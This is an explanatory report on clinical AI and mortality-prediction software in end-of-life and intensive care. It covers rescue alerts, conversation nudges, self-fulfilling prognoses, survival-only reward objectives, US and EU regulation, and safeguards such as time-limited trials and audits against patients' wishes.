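The answers a test offers can matter as much as its description of the patient. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) tested four models on pain relief after surgery. When the models had no guidelines to consult, adding two dose options to the same cases reduced their agreement with experts by an average of 21 percentage points. End-of-life decisions may be sensitive in the same way. The premature baby's case expressly rules out a time-limited trial, but more than a third of the Amsterdam doctors would choose one for the 70-year-old who might accept the disabilities. In a test with only two options, those doctors, and any model that would agree with them, would appear more certain than they are.

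Models also differ from one another. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, put 60 short dilemmas to five models, and pairs of models agreed 79% of the time. The study did not include doctors' answers, and a "yes" meant more treatment in some dilemmas but had nothing to do with treatment in others. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) used questions designed to expose bias and found it in a substantial proportion of answers from GPT-4o, an older model. The bias involved ethnicity, diagnosis and age, so replacing the Amsterdam model with a language model would not necessarily remove the problem of age.

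Giving language models the Amsterdam forms would be a more direct test. Researchers could estimate the same coefficients for each model and see whether it gives more weight to age, or less to the patient's wishes, than doctors do. They would have to repeat the test for new versions. When Chandak and colleagues ran their 50 cases on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the model's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of them, and the weight on autonomy had roughly doubled, to 12%.

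## Mortality predictions and alerts in hospital use

Hospitals have used software for years to predict which patients will deteriorate or die, while language models that advise on life support are still mostly confined to experiments. On a general ward, a high score can alert a team to try to prevent the patient's death. In a cancer clinic, it can prompt the doctor to ask what the patient wants from the time left. The calculations may be similar, but the errors have different consequences. A false alarm on the ward wastes a team's visit, but if a wrong forecast persuades doctors to stop treatment, a patient who would have lived may die.

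### Alerts that summon a rescue team

Many hospitals have rapid response teams, critical-care staff who come to a ward when a patient gets worse. The study by Nahass and colleagues mentioned at the start tested automatic calls to these teams at 11 hospitals in one New Jersey group. The calls were triggered by the Epic Deterioration Index, software built into a widely used health-record system. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains that the index recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. A score above 60 sends a notification straight to the team's mobile devices.

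The researchers compared outcomes in 23,132 high-risk patients before and after the hospitals introduced the system. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to the hospital group, RWJBarnabas Health (2026). The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk and 24% lower without it, so part of the fall probably came from a change in the patients. At the original death rate, the adjusted reduction means roughly 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients.

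Nobody assigned patients or hospitals to the alerts at random, and the hospitals changed other things too. They trained staff, and the group's chief medical officer told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that they made sure a full team was available at all hours. The researchers credit the whole programme. Pennic treats the steady number of intensive-care transfers as proof that early visits prevent unnecessary transfers, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that.

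The system sends no alert for patients receiving comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to prolong life. Pennic does not list DNR orders among the exceptions, which is reasonable because those orders cover only CPR. But the team will also rush to patients who would refuse intensive care but whose wishes nobody has recorded. The woman with the brain injury would be one of them if she moved to a ward before anyone recorded her son's account of her wishes.

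Counting only deaths in hospital has the same drawback here as in published death rates. If a team's visit leads a patient to go home to die, the hospital records one fewer death, even though the patient has not lived longer. RWJBarnabas Health gives no figures for deaths after discharge, so its results do not show how much of the improvement came from patients dying elsewhere. It also gives no figures for how well survivors could think and move.

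An earlier programme at Kaiser Permanente in northern California provides better evidence on both points. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes an alert that 19 hospitals introduced one after another between 2016 and 2019. Every hour, the software estimated each ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours and raised an alert when the risk reached 8%. Nurses working remotely reviewed the record and contacted a rapid response nurse on the ward, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could start a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.

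The alert system scored patients with DNR orders like everyone else, but it did not score patients on comfort care alone, and the main analysis excluded them. Within 30 days of reaching the alert threshold, 15.8% of patients died where the alerts were running, compared with 20.4% where they had not yet started. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the alerts. The unadjusted gap was just as large for deaths in hospital (9.8% against 14.4%), so the hospitals had not simply moved deaths elsewhere.

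The researchers also counted patients who were alive after 30 days, out of hospital and not readmitted. The share was 66.3% with the alerts and 62.5% without them. For every 100 patients who reached the threshold, between four and five more were alive with the alerts, and nearly four more were alive and out of hospital. This suggests that most of the additional survivors were no longer in hospital, but the researchers had not chosen this measure in advance. It also provides little information about recovery, because an unconscious patient in a nursing home would count as a success.

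Patients were also less likely to die without a referral to palliative care when the alerts were running. The researchers found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate and could not rule out a general change in the hospitals' culture. Escobar also cites a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths or transfers to intensive care. In another study, ward nurses largely ignored an automated score.

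Even the number of rapid response calls is an ambiguous result. In New Jersey, the alert was supposed to work by prompting more calls. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), which covers 9,938 patients at one academic hospital that used the same Epic score, counts a call as a bad outcome, along with a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. It reports that the risk of having any of the three was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alerts.

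A rapid response team called to a deteriorating patient may be the first to ask whether she wants to be resuscitated, so an alert can also lead to a decision against resuscitation. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas of a British hospital before and after it automated its alerts. Notifications to the rapid response team rose from 405 to 524, and the number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. Deaths fell from 173 to 147, although there were slightly more patients in the second period.

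### Predictions that prompt a conversation

Cancer doctors correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to 12 months, according to research cited in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020). Many patients therefore die without having discussed their goals. The study tested whether mortality predictions could make doctors raise the subject earlier at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. The clinics adopted the system in random order, so the study could compare those already using it with those still waiting.

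Every Thursday, the software estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians received an email showing how many serious-illness conversations they had held and how they compared with colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six of their highest-risk patients, each with at least a 10% risk of death. Unless they had opted out, clinicians also received a text message on the morning of the appointment reminding them to consider having the conversation. The list described the patients as people "who may benefit from" a conversation. That wording would be harder to mistake for a reason to stop treatment than a figure such as a 40% risk of death.

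After 16 weeks, the share of high-risk appointments with a documented serious illness conversation had risen from 3.6% to 15.2%. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a 40-week follow-up of the clinics. In that follow-up, the share rose from 3.4% to 13.5% for high-risk appointments, as mentioned earlier, and from 1.3% to 4.4% across all appointments.

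The researchers also looked at how patients who died had spent their last weeks.

| Among patients who died | Before the prompts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-illness conversation on record | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

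Late cancer treatment was the only outcome, apart from the conversations themselves, that changed by more than chance could easily explain. The size of that effect is uncertain, partly because only 24 patients had received late treatment before the prompts. The table implies that the odds of late treatment fell by about 30%, but the estimate was 75% after adjusting for clinic and time period. Among high-risk patients alone, the difference could have been due to chance.

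Doctors in the SUPPORT study received survival forecasts in the 1990s but did not change their behaviour. The Pennsylvania prompts did affect what doctors did, perhaps because they were tied to one specific action on a particular morning. But most of what happened at the end of life stayed the same, as it had in SUPPORT. The Pennsylvania trial did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, or whether they received the treatment they wanted.

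Mistaken predictions did little harm here. Of the 2,261 patients the software marked as high-risk, 35.2% died during the study. At worst, the others had an early conversation about their wishes. The software also failed to flag 622 of the 1,417 patients who died. If doctors had used the software's predictions to decide whose treatment to stop, they could have cut short hundreds of lives.

*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether further prompts would help. The clinicians of all 4,450 high-risk patients received the text reminders. Some clinicians also received weekly comparisons with colleagues, and some patients received a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. After six months, 11.2% of patients had a conversation on record with the reminders alone, compared with 11.5%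 with either addition and 14.1% with both. The increase from reminders alone to both additions was barely statistically significant. Neither palliative care referrals nor aggressive treatment near death changed significantly.

Of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire, 88.3% wanted to know "all the details", and 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. Most people in the planning survey described earlier put avoiding major health problems first, but the questions and respondents were different, and patients may become less willing once they know which treatments "everything" includes. Still, many of the patients whom the software selects for a conversation want more treatment. A hospital that judged these conversations by how much treatment they prevented would count the conversations with those patients as failures.

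Changing the default had a larger effect than adding reminders. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), software identified 562 patients with advanced cancer at community clinics. For one group, the system automatically ordered a palliative care consultation, and doctors who opted out had to give a reason. In that group, 44% had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care, and 6% received cancer drugs near death, compared with 16%.

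Few prediction tools have been tested in randomised trials. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a review, describes three randomised trials with better results than usual care, including one in which patients had less pain. Studies that only build and validate a model usually report its accuracy but rarely report whether patients' care changed.

### How a prediction can make itself true

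A self-fulfilling prediction can greatly distort the record. Suppose, for example, that software flags 100 intensive-care patients as likely to die. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of them, who all die, and continue to treat the other 20, of whom five survive. The record shows 95 deaths among 100 patients, which seems to confirm the prediction. But if the 80 had also been treated and a quarter of them had survived, as in the treated group, 20 more patients would have lived and the death rate would have been 75%.

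If $w$ is the share of patients from whom doctors withdraw treatment, all of whom die, and $m$ is the death rate with continued treatment, the recorded death rate is

$$M = w + (1-w)m$$

With $w = 0.80$ and $m = 0.75$, this gives 0.95. If developers retrain the software on these records, and doctors withdraw treatment from 95% of the next 100 such patients because the forecast is now 95%, the recorded death rate rises to 98.75%. If doctors then withdraw treatment at that rate, the next death rate is about 99.7%. Treatment would still save one patient in four, but almost nobody would receive it. Prince and colleagues warn of this loop, noting that AI may absorb predicted outcomes as data.

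The 75% figure assumes that the 80 patients would have fared like the 20 if their treatment had continued. Doctors usually continue treatment for those they think have the best chance, so the true figure is probably between 75% and 95%. The sample is also small, and five survivors among 20 treated patients is consistent with a survival rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Some withdrawals may also have been right, because the patient would have refused treatment whatever the chances. But it is a mistake to tell the next family that patients like theirs die 95% of the time, when they want to know what would happen if treatment continued.

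### Evidence from brain injury and cardiac arrest

*Mortality associated with withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for patients with severe traumatic brain injury* (Turgeon et al., 2011) covered 720 patients at six Canadian trauma centres. About 70% of the deaths followed a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and about half of these came within the first three days. The share of deaths that followed such a decision ranged from 45% to 87% across the hospitals. A model trained to predict death at the hospital with the highest share would learn much about that hospital's decisions as well as the effects of brain injury.

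Researchers can estimate what might have happened without withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment by comparing patients who died after it with similar patients whose treatment continued. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders et al., 2024) made this comparison for American brain-injury patients. Of the 56 comparison patients followed to six months, 31 had died by then. More than 30% of the survivors were at least independent at home, which is level 4 on the Glasgow Outcome Scale-Extended (GOSE). Recovery was slower and less common among the patients whose doctors would have been most likely to withdraw treatment.

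Elmer and colleagues (2016) made a similar estimate for cardiac arrest in *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis with mortality after cardiac arrest*. A third of the patients who died in hospital had treatment withdrawn within 72 hours because doctors expected a poor neurological outcome. The researchers estimated that 26% of this group would otherwise have survived, including 16% who would have had good function.

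Both comparisons can adjust only for what the records contain. A doctor at the bedside may have seen a sign of severe damage that nobody recorded, in which case the matched patients were not alike, so the estimates are probably somewhat optimistic. But they would have to be almost completely wrong for early withdrawal to have caused no avoidable deaths. The woman on the ventilator, ten days after her fall, belongs to a group for whom such forecasts have been wrong before.

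### Accurate models that do harm

Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can still predict well after a hospital adopts it, even though its use has harmed patients.

An accurate mortality prediction can harm patients when a hospital uses it to decide whom to treat. Consider a hypothetical cancer in which half the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40% of the first group and 70% of the second live for a year, and a model trained on their records predicts both rates correctly. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients with the poorer prognosis, to spare them the burden of treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, and without it only 10% of those patients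 live for a year.

The C statistic, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example, the score rises from 0.65 before the hospital adopts the model to 0.81 afterwards. The model appears to have improved, even though 30 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours have died.

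The model predicted 40% survival and only 10% survived, so comparing its predictions with the results would reveal a problem. But if the developers then retrained it on the new records, it would predict 10%, and the discrepancy that showed the harm would disappear. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose percentages are equally accurate before and after adoption cannot have changed outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment. A hospital that wants its predictions to save lives should therefore expect some of them to become wrong.

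Rescue alerts can run into the opposite problem. If the software flags 1,000 patients of whom 231 would have died, and the response team reduces the deaths to 186, the new records will understate such patients' risk without the team. Software retrained on those records could rank similar patients lower and stop sending the alerts that helped prevent some of those deaths.

### Treatment limitations recorded as plain deaths

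In the simplest training data, each patient has a single entry for the outcome, dead or alive. A patient who died despite every treatment gets the same entry as one who died after doctors removed her ventilator at her request. The order that would distinguish them may be in a free-text note, or a doctor may have entered it an hour before the death. The sepsis software described earlier had the same gap in its training data when it learned to give some of the sickest patients less support.

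DNR orders can distort a prediction in another way if the software uses them as an input. In an invented group of 100 patients with the same illness, 12 of the 70 without a DNR order die (about 17%), as do 15 of the 30 with one (50%). A patient's predicted risk could rise from 17% to 50% when she signs an order, although her illness has not changed. Part of the difference is informative, since people who sign such orders are often sicker in ways the record doesn't show. The rest reflects CPR and other treatment that staff did not give. If doctors read the higher figure as a worse prognosis, a patient who refused only CPR may lose treatment that she wanted.

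Developers can exclude patients whose doctors limited treatment, as the AI Clinician's developers did when treatment seemed to have been withdrawn. In the example of 100 flagged patients, this would remove the 80 and give a death rate of 75%. But the model would have learned only from patients whom doctors thought worth treating. It would still produce a confident-looking percentage for the others, and their families would have no way to tell that it hadn't learned from such patients.

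A related method keeps each patient in the data until treatment stops and counts what would have happened next as unknown. This uses more of the record, but the standard version assumes that patients whose treatment stopped had the same prospects as similar patients whose treatment continued. If doctors stopped treatment because they noticed something that isn't in the record, the prediction will be too hopeful. Overcorrecting can therefore harm patients too, because a prediction that is too hopeful can lead doctors to keep a patient on a ventilator for weeks against her wishes.

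Statisticians can also give extra weight to treated patients who resemble those from whom doctors withdrew treatment. If doctors treated 20 patients in 100, each treated patient would represent five on average. If they treated only one, that patient would represent all 100, and the estimated survival rate would be either zero or 100%. Weighting works best where doctors disagree about whether to continue treatment, so the differences between Canadian trauma centres, though troubling for patients, would give researchers some evidence about its effects.

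Kaiser's developers avoided part of the problem by choosing a different event to predict. Their software estimates the risk of an unplanned move to intensive care or a death on the ward among patients who want full resuscitation. This keeps many expected deaths from counting as deterioration. The measure suits an alert meant for rescue, but it would not help a family in intensive care decide whether to continue treatment.

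A more modest correction is to record death after withdrawal of treatment as a separate outcome. Software could then show that of 100 similar patients, 80 died after doctors withdrew treatment, 15 died despite treatment and five survived. Those figures would tell the son of the woman with the brain injury much more than a 95% risk of death. He could ask why doctors had stopped treatment so often, and how the 20 patients whose treatment continued had differed from the rest. Hospitals would have to record each decision and the reason for it, which many now do only in notes, if at all.

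Van Amsterdam and colleagues want developers to judge a model by what happens to patients when a hospital starts to use it. The Pennsylvania trial shows that a health system can introduce predictions in random order and compare the results. A trial of forecasts in intensive care would need to record why treatment stopped and how survivors fared, since a rise in deaths could mean that doctors gave up too early or that they respected more patients' refusals of treatment. If no hospital continues treatment for a certain kind of patient, researchers cannot learn by reweighting the records whether any of those patients would have lived.

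## Safeguards in law, design and bedside practice

Several groups could notice that a system is designed only to maximize survival, or that its forecasts lead doctors to give up on patients too early. Regulators may review the software before hospitals buy it, developers decide what to disclose, doctors choose whether to follow the advice, and researchers can check what happened to patients.

### Which software American regulators review

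The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as one. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians a prediction, alert or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. The agency's current guidance on the exemption, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists as final, dates from January 2026. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on the guidance, gives four conditions that exempt software must meet:

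1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or streams of readings from monitors.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results, guidelines and published studies.
3. It offers recommendations to health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets them check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

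Urgent advice fails the fourth condition because a doctor has too little time to check it. The FDA also expects automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, to be stronger in an emergency. Because of this bias, a doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act when the software gives no prompt.

Software that raises an alarm for sepsis therefore remains a device, as does software that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements to guide immediate treatment. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use the estimate to plan and make shared decisions before the operation. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full text, includes an example closer to sepsis treatment. Software that reads a patient's daily blood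 tests and offers several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt, but a system that chose a dose every hour for a patient in shock would not be.

Urgency is a sensible test of whether rescue alerts need review, but a poor one for forecasts that might lead doctors to stop treatment. Ten days after her fall, the woman on the ventilator does not need a decision within minutes. A program that predicted her chance of recovery from ordinary entries in her record might therefore escape review, although a mistake could lead to her death. A program that read her brain scans to make the same prediction would count as a medical device.

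The FDA also plans not to enforce its rules when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the agency will decide when that is the case. In disputes over life support, doctors and families often disagree about whether there is only one appropriate option.

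The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software disclose the intended users and patients, the inputs, the general method, the data and the validation results. It also recommends that the software show what is missing from a patient's record. The list does not include the objective, so a developer could accurately describe a system as machine learning trained on intensive-care records without mentioning that its reward was the same for every survivor. FDA reviewers may ask about the objective when they assess a device, but the guidance includes no instruction to do so. No known study has tested whether their review reduces either error.

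### The American rule on discrimination

A separate federal rule, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" by hospitals and other health programmes that receive money from the health department. The term covers paper scoring charts as well as AI. Since 1 May 2025 these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

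In 2026 the health department gave notice that a court had struck down the gender identity provisions of the 2024 health nondiscrimination rule, as IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and* (2026) reports. The other provisions remain in force, according to PRIA's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*.

This rule mainly guards against giving up too early on older or disabled patients. An American hospital that adopted the Amsterdam model, in which age had the most influence, would have to identify age as an input and consider how to reduce the risk. But the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not the outcome they optimise. A survival reward raises no obvious problem under the rule, because it scores a disabled survivor the same as any other survivor. An objective that gave less weight to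 survival with a disability would be much harder to defend, and separate federal rules already limit such weights. The law therefore gives American developers a reason to keep survival as the goal, regardless of what the individual patient wants.

### The European duty to state the objective

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of every high-risk system to prepare the technical documentation set out in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. This documentation must state "what the system is designed to optimise for", explain the main design choices and assumptions, and describe why the performance measures are appropriate. It must also cover foreseeable unintended outcomes and the arrangements for human oversight.

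De Lazzaro and colleagues write that many decision-support systems in intensive care count as high-risk, though the classification depends on a system's purpose, autonomy and potential effect. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that some lower-risk devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, could fall outside the high-risk category. Industry groups wanted medical devices to follow only their own sector's rules. The European Parliament proposed a change in that direction, but the final agreement left the devices under both those rules and the AI rules.

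These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. By August 2027 the European Commission must also specify where existing product law gives equal protection. It may limit some of the AI Act's duties in those areas, including the duty to prepare technical documentation.

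As of December 2026, none of these three sets of rules requires the developer of a medical AI system to state the system's objective. When the European duty to do so begins, the documentation will go to authorities and to the organisations that assess products, but the Act does not require the developer to give it to patients or their families. A developer could comply by writing "survival at 28 days" and defending that choice, though the documentation would at least give an assessor a reason to ask what happens to the survivors.

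### What developers can disclose

Developers can adopt safeguards before the law requires them. Zhao wants them to document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be overridden. For the reward learned from discharge summaries, such a record would have shown that researchers ranked the five grades and that no patients took part. If a language model turns a hospital's aims into a reward, Zhao wants a record linking what people asked for to each term in the reward, and each term to the software's behaviour.

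A developer should also report how the recommendations change when the objective changes. In the earlier example of two treatments, A left ten of every 100 patients well enough to go home and another 30 in a vegetative state, while B sent 35 home and left no other survivors. Let going home count as 1, death as 0 and survival in a vegetative state as $w$. Treatment A scores higher only if

$$10 + 30w > 35, \qquad w > 0.83 \text{ (approximately)}$$

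A hospital that knew this figure would see that recommending A depends on valuing a vegetative state almost as highly as going home. It could then ask whether its patients would agree with that judgment, which someone like Helga Wanglie's husband might share.

Showing the outcomes separately leaves more of that judgement to the patient or family. This could help prevent either error, but each number is then based on fewer past cases and needs a margin of error. The FDA also warns developers against overloading doctors with information. A full set of outcomes suits a family meeting, where people have time to discuss it, better than an hourly dosing alert.

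None of these disclosures has been shown to improve patients' care. The argument for them is that people can challenge an objective only if they know what it is.

### Checking what the patient has said

Before making a recommendation, software can check the patient's code status (whether staff should attempt resuscitation), any advance directive, medical orders and notes of what a surrogate has said. This mainly guards against treatment the patient has refused. The software has to repeat the check before each new recommendation because a patient or surrogate may change an order during the stay.

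The software should treat a clear refusal that fits the situation as a hard limit, rather than as a penalty to be weighed against survival. But a crude check could lead to undertreatment if it treated a do-not-resuscitate order as a refusal of other treatment too.

The record may also be wrong, as it often was in the study of very old patients. Software can reliably find an order, but a doctor or nurse still has to confirm that the patient meant it and that it applies now.

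### Time-limited trials

A time-limited trial is intensive treatment given for an agreed period, then continued or stopped depending on the results. Doctors and family agree at the start on what they hope to see, what would count as getting worse, and when they will meet again. The trial gives the patient a chance to recover without committing her to months of treatment.

In one of the main studies, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, Dong Chang and colleagues trained doctors at three public hospitals in California to offer time-limited trials to seriously ill patients at risk of treatment that would not help them. They then compared 113 patients from before the training with 96 from after it. The share whose families had a formal meeting with doctors rose from 60% to 96%. Doctors also asked about patients' values much more often. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7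 days to 7.4, and fewer patients went on a ventilator.

About 58% of patients died in hospital in both periods. That is reassuring, but the study had so few patients that it could have missed a rise or fall of around 13 percentage points. The study was also not randomized, so other changes at the hospitals might explain some of the results. A shorter stay is a benefit only if the patient would not have wanted the extra days.

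The right length for a trial of intensive care depends on the illness. In 2016 Mark Shrime and colleagues simulated trials of different lengths for cancer patients. One to four days could be enough for patients with solid tumours and a poor prognosis, while patients with blood cancers or less severe illness seemed to benefit from longer trials.

Patients with brain injuries need even more time. Many of the additional survivors in the RESCUEicp surgery trial improved between six months and two years, so two weeks without speech would be little evidence of whether the woman who fell down the stairs might eventually talk. But a short trial of treatment could show whether she was starting to respond, or whether new complications had made recovery less likely. Her doctors and son could then agree to continue for another period or to stop. If they treated the date as a deadline for withdrawing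 the ventilator, the trial would not prevent the second error.

### Conversations and ethics consultation

Conversations about goals of care can prevent both errors, because a patient may ask for more treatment or for less. Getting doctors to hold these conversations is difficult. In a randomised trial that Randall Curtis and colleagues published in 2023, doctors of 1,255 seriously ill hospital patients received a one-page guide to starting one. Within 30 days, 34.5% of these patients had a goals-of-care discussion on record, compared with 30.4% of 1,257 patients receiving usual care.

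More meetings do not always help families. In 2016, Shannon Carson and colleagues reported a trial of meetings led by palliative care specialists for families of patients who had spent at least a week on a ventilator. The meetings did not reduce relatives' anxiety or depression, and their symptoms of post-traumatic stress were somewhat worse. Families in both groups could also talk to the intensive-care team, so the trial does not show that families would do better without such conversations. It does suggest that hospitals should not count meetings and assume that each one helped.

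When a conversation turns into a dispute, an ethics consultant can help establish what the patient wanted and what each side is arguing about. Schneiderman, who had helped define futility, led a randomised trial of ethics consultations with 551 patients at seven American hospitals. It found no overall difference in deaths. Among patients who died in hospital, those offered a consultation spent about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Most of the staff and families who took part found the consultations helpful.

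These results, published in 2003, are fairly good evidence that consultation can shorten treatment for patients who will die anyway. They are weaker evidence that it protects patients from having treatment stopped too soon, because the trial did not test whether each decision matched the patient's wishes. A consultant who advises also has a different role from a committee that can authorise withdrawal, as in Texas. Prince and colleagues report that the American Medical Association recommends a five-step process for resolving a disagreement before anyone refers it to an ethics committee, seeks a transfer or stops treatment.

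### Human sign-off

Developers often answer concerns about AI by promising that a doctor will make the final decision. The doctor could stop either error if they recognise the bad advice and feel free to reject it. De Lazzaro and colleagues note that legal responsibility depends partly on the degree of human oversight, so a doctor who approves the advice may carry more of the blame.

Clinicians do not reliably notice bad advice from AI. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding images meant to explain the model's reasoning barely helped, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI.

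Those clinicians had a correct diagnosis to find, but a doctor checking a treatment system whose goal is survival may have no such clear standard. Sign-off is therefore better at catching a dangerous dose than a questionable goal, because the recommended dose can be medically sound and still be part of a course of treatment that the patient would have refused.

Zhao recommends that developers specify when doctors can override the software, and that evaluators record each override and how long the doctor took to respond. A very low override rate could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Hospitals could find out which by having independent doctors review a random sample of accepted recommendations. They should also record whether the advice changed what doctors wrote in the notes, because future software may learn from those notes.

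### Standards for testing clinical AI

Researchers have agreed on several checklists for reporting studies of clinical AI. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials and includes an item on how the software's output influenced decisions. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies with real patients. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models, and researchers who follow it explain why they chose the outcome that the model predicts, which comes close to explaining the choice of objective. But a checklist can only make a study easier to judge, and a trial could satisfy CONSORT-AI with survival as its only measure of success.

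In *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, Yeh, Shih, De Backer and colleagues (2026) developed and validated the framework through consensus among experts from several countries, including Leo Anthony Celi, who helped to build the AI Clinician. This kind of validation can show that experts consider the criteria relevant, but not that hospitals using them choose better systems or that their patients do better. Software that learns drug doses from tables of measurements, as the AI Clinician did, is not generative AI and needs other standards.

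Zhao proposes testing treatment policies in stages. Developers would start with old records and simulations, then try the system at other hospitals. Next they would run it silently on current patients, without showing doctors the advice. After that, they would offer limited advice and test it in a controlled study. Once the system launched, a hospital would keep monitoring recommendations, outcomes and overrides, and withdraw the system if these changed for the worse. Silent testing could reveal, before anyone follows a sepsis policy, that it gives the sickest patients too little treatment, but few intensive-care systems have reached that stage.

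The choice of outcome is as important as the design of the study. It is useful to measure days alive and at home as well as survival. Over 90 days, a patient who goes home on day 20 and stays there scores 70, while one who spends the whole period unconscious in hospital scores zero. As with ventilator-free days, the score depends on how researchers count deaths. Someone who goes home on day 10 to receive comfort care and dies on day 40 has spent 30 days where she wanted to be, but in some versions of the measure everyone who dies within the period scores zero. For people who already lived in a nursing home, going back there should count as going home.

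An audit comparing the care patients received with the care they wanted would test for both errors directly. Reviewers would use records and interviews to establish what each patient in a sample had wanted, then count unwanted treatment and unwanted limits on treatment separately. The Kaiser Permanente survey described earlier did something similar but covered only people who had died. An audit of clinical AI would also have to include survivors, since some may have been kept alive against their wishes.

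### A worked check of an imaginary sepsis adviser

Suppose a company sells software that makes hourly recommendations about fluids, blood-pressure drugs, ventilation and dialysis. Its reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Its inputs include the patient's age but not the patient's wishes.

A 78-year-old man arrives with septic shock. His advance directive, which the hospital has on file, accepts intensive care but refuses prolonged treatment likely to leave him in permanent nursing care. The software compares two plans, and in this example its estimates are correct.

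| Outcome per 100 similar patients after 90 days | Full treatment for as long as needed | Full treatment for five days, then no new organ support |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 20 | 20 |
| In permanent nursing care | 25 | 5 |
| Dead | 55 | 75 |
| Average reward | −10 | −50 |

The software recommends the first plan by a wide margin. All 20 of the additional survivors under that plan are in permanent nursing care, the outcome the man wanted to avoid. A safeguard might reveal this problem with the reward, protect him from its effects, or do neither.

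| Safeguard | Would it reveal the problem with the reward? | Would it protect this man? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review | Probably not, since survival is a normal aim in sepsis | No |
| American discrimination rule | No, though the hospital must identify age as an input | No |
| European technical documentation | Yes, to assessors, once the duty applies | Not directly |
| Published objective, with results for other objectives | Yes | Only if the hospital acts on it |
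| Separate outcomes on the screen | Yes, to an attentive doctor | Yes, if someone compares them with his directive |
| Check of recorded wishes | No | Yes, if the software finds the directive and a doctor confirms its meaning |
| Time-limited trial | No | Probably, if doctors set its goals from his directive |
| Doctor's sign-off alone | Probably not, because each hourly step looks reasonable | Unreliably |
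| Randomised trial measuring only survival | No | No |
| Randomised trial that also measures days at home | Yes | No, but it could help later patients |
| Audit against patients' wishes | Yes, afterwards | No, but it could help later patients |

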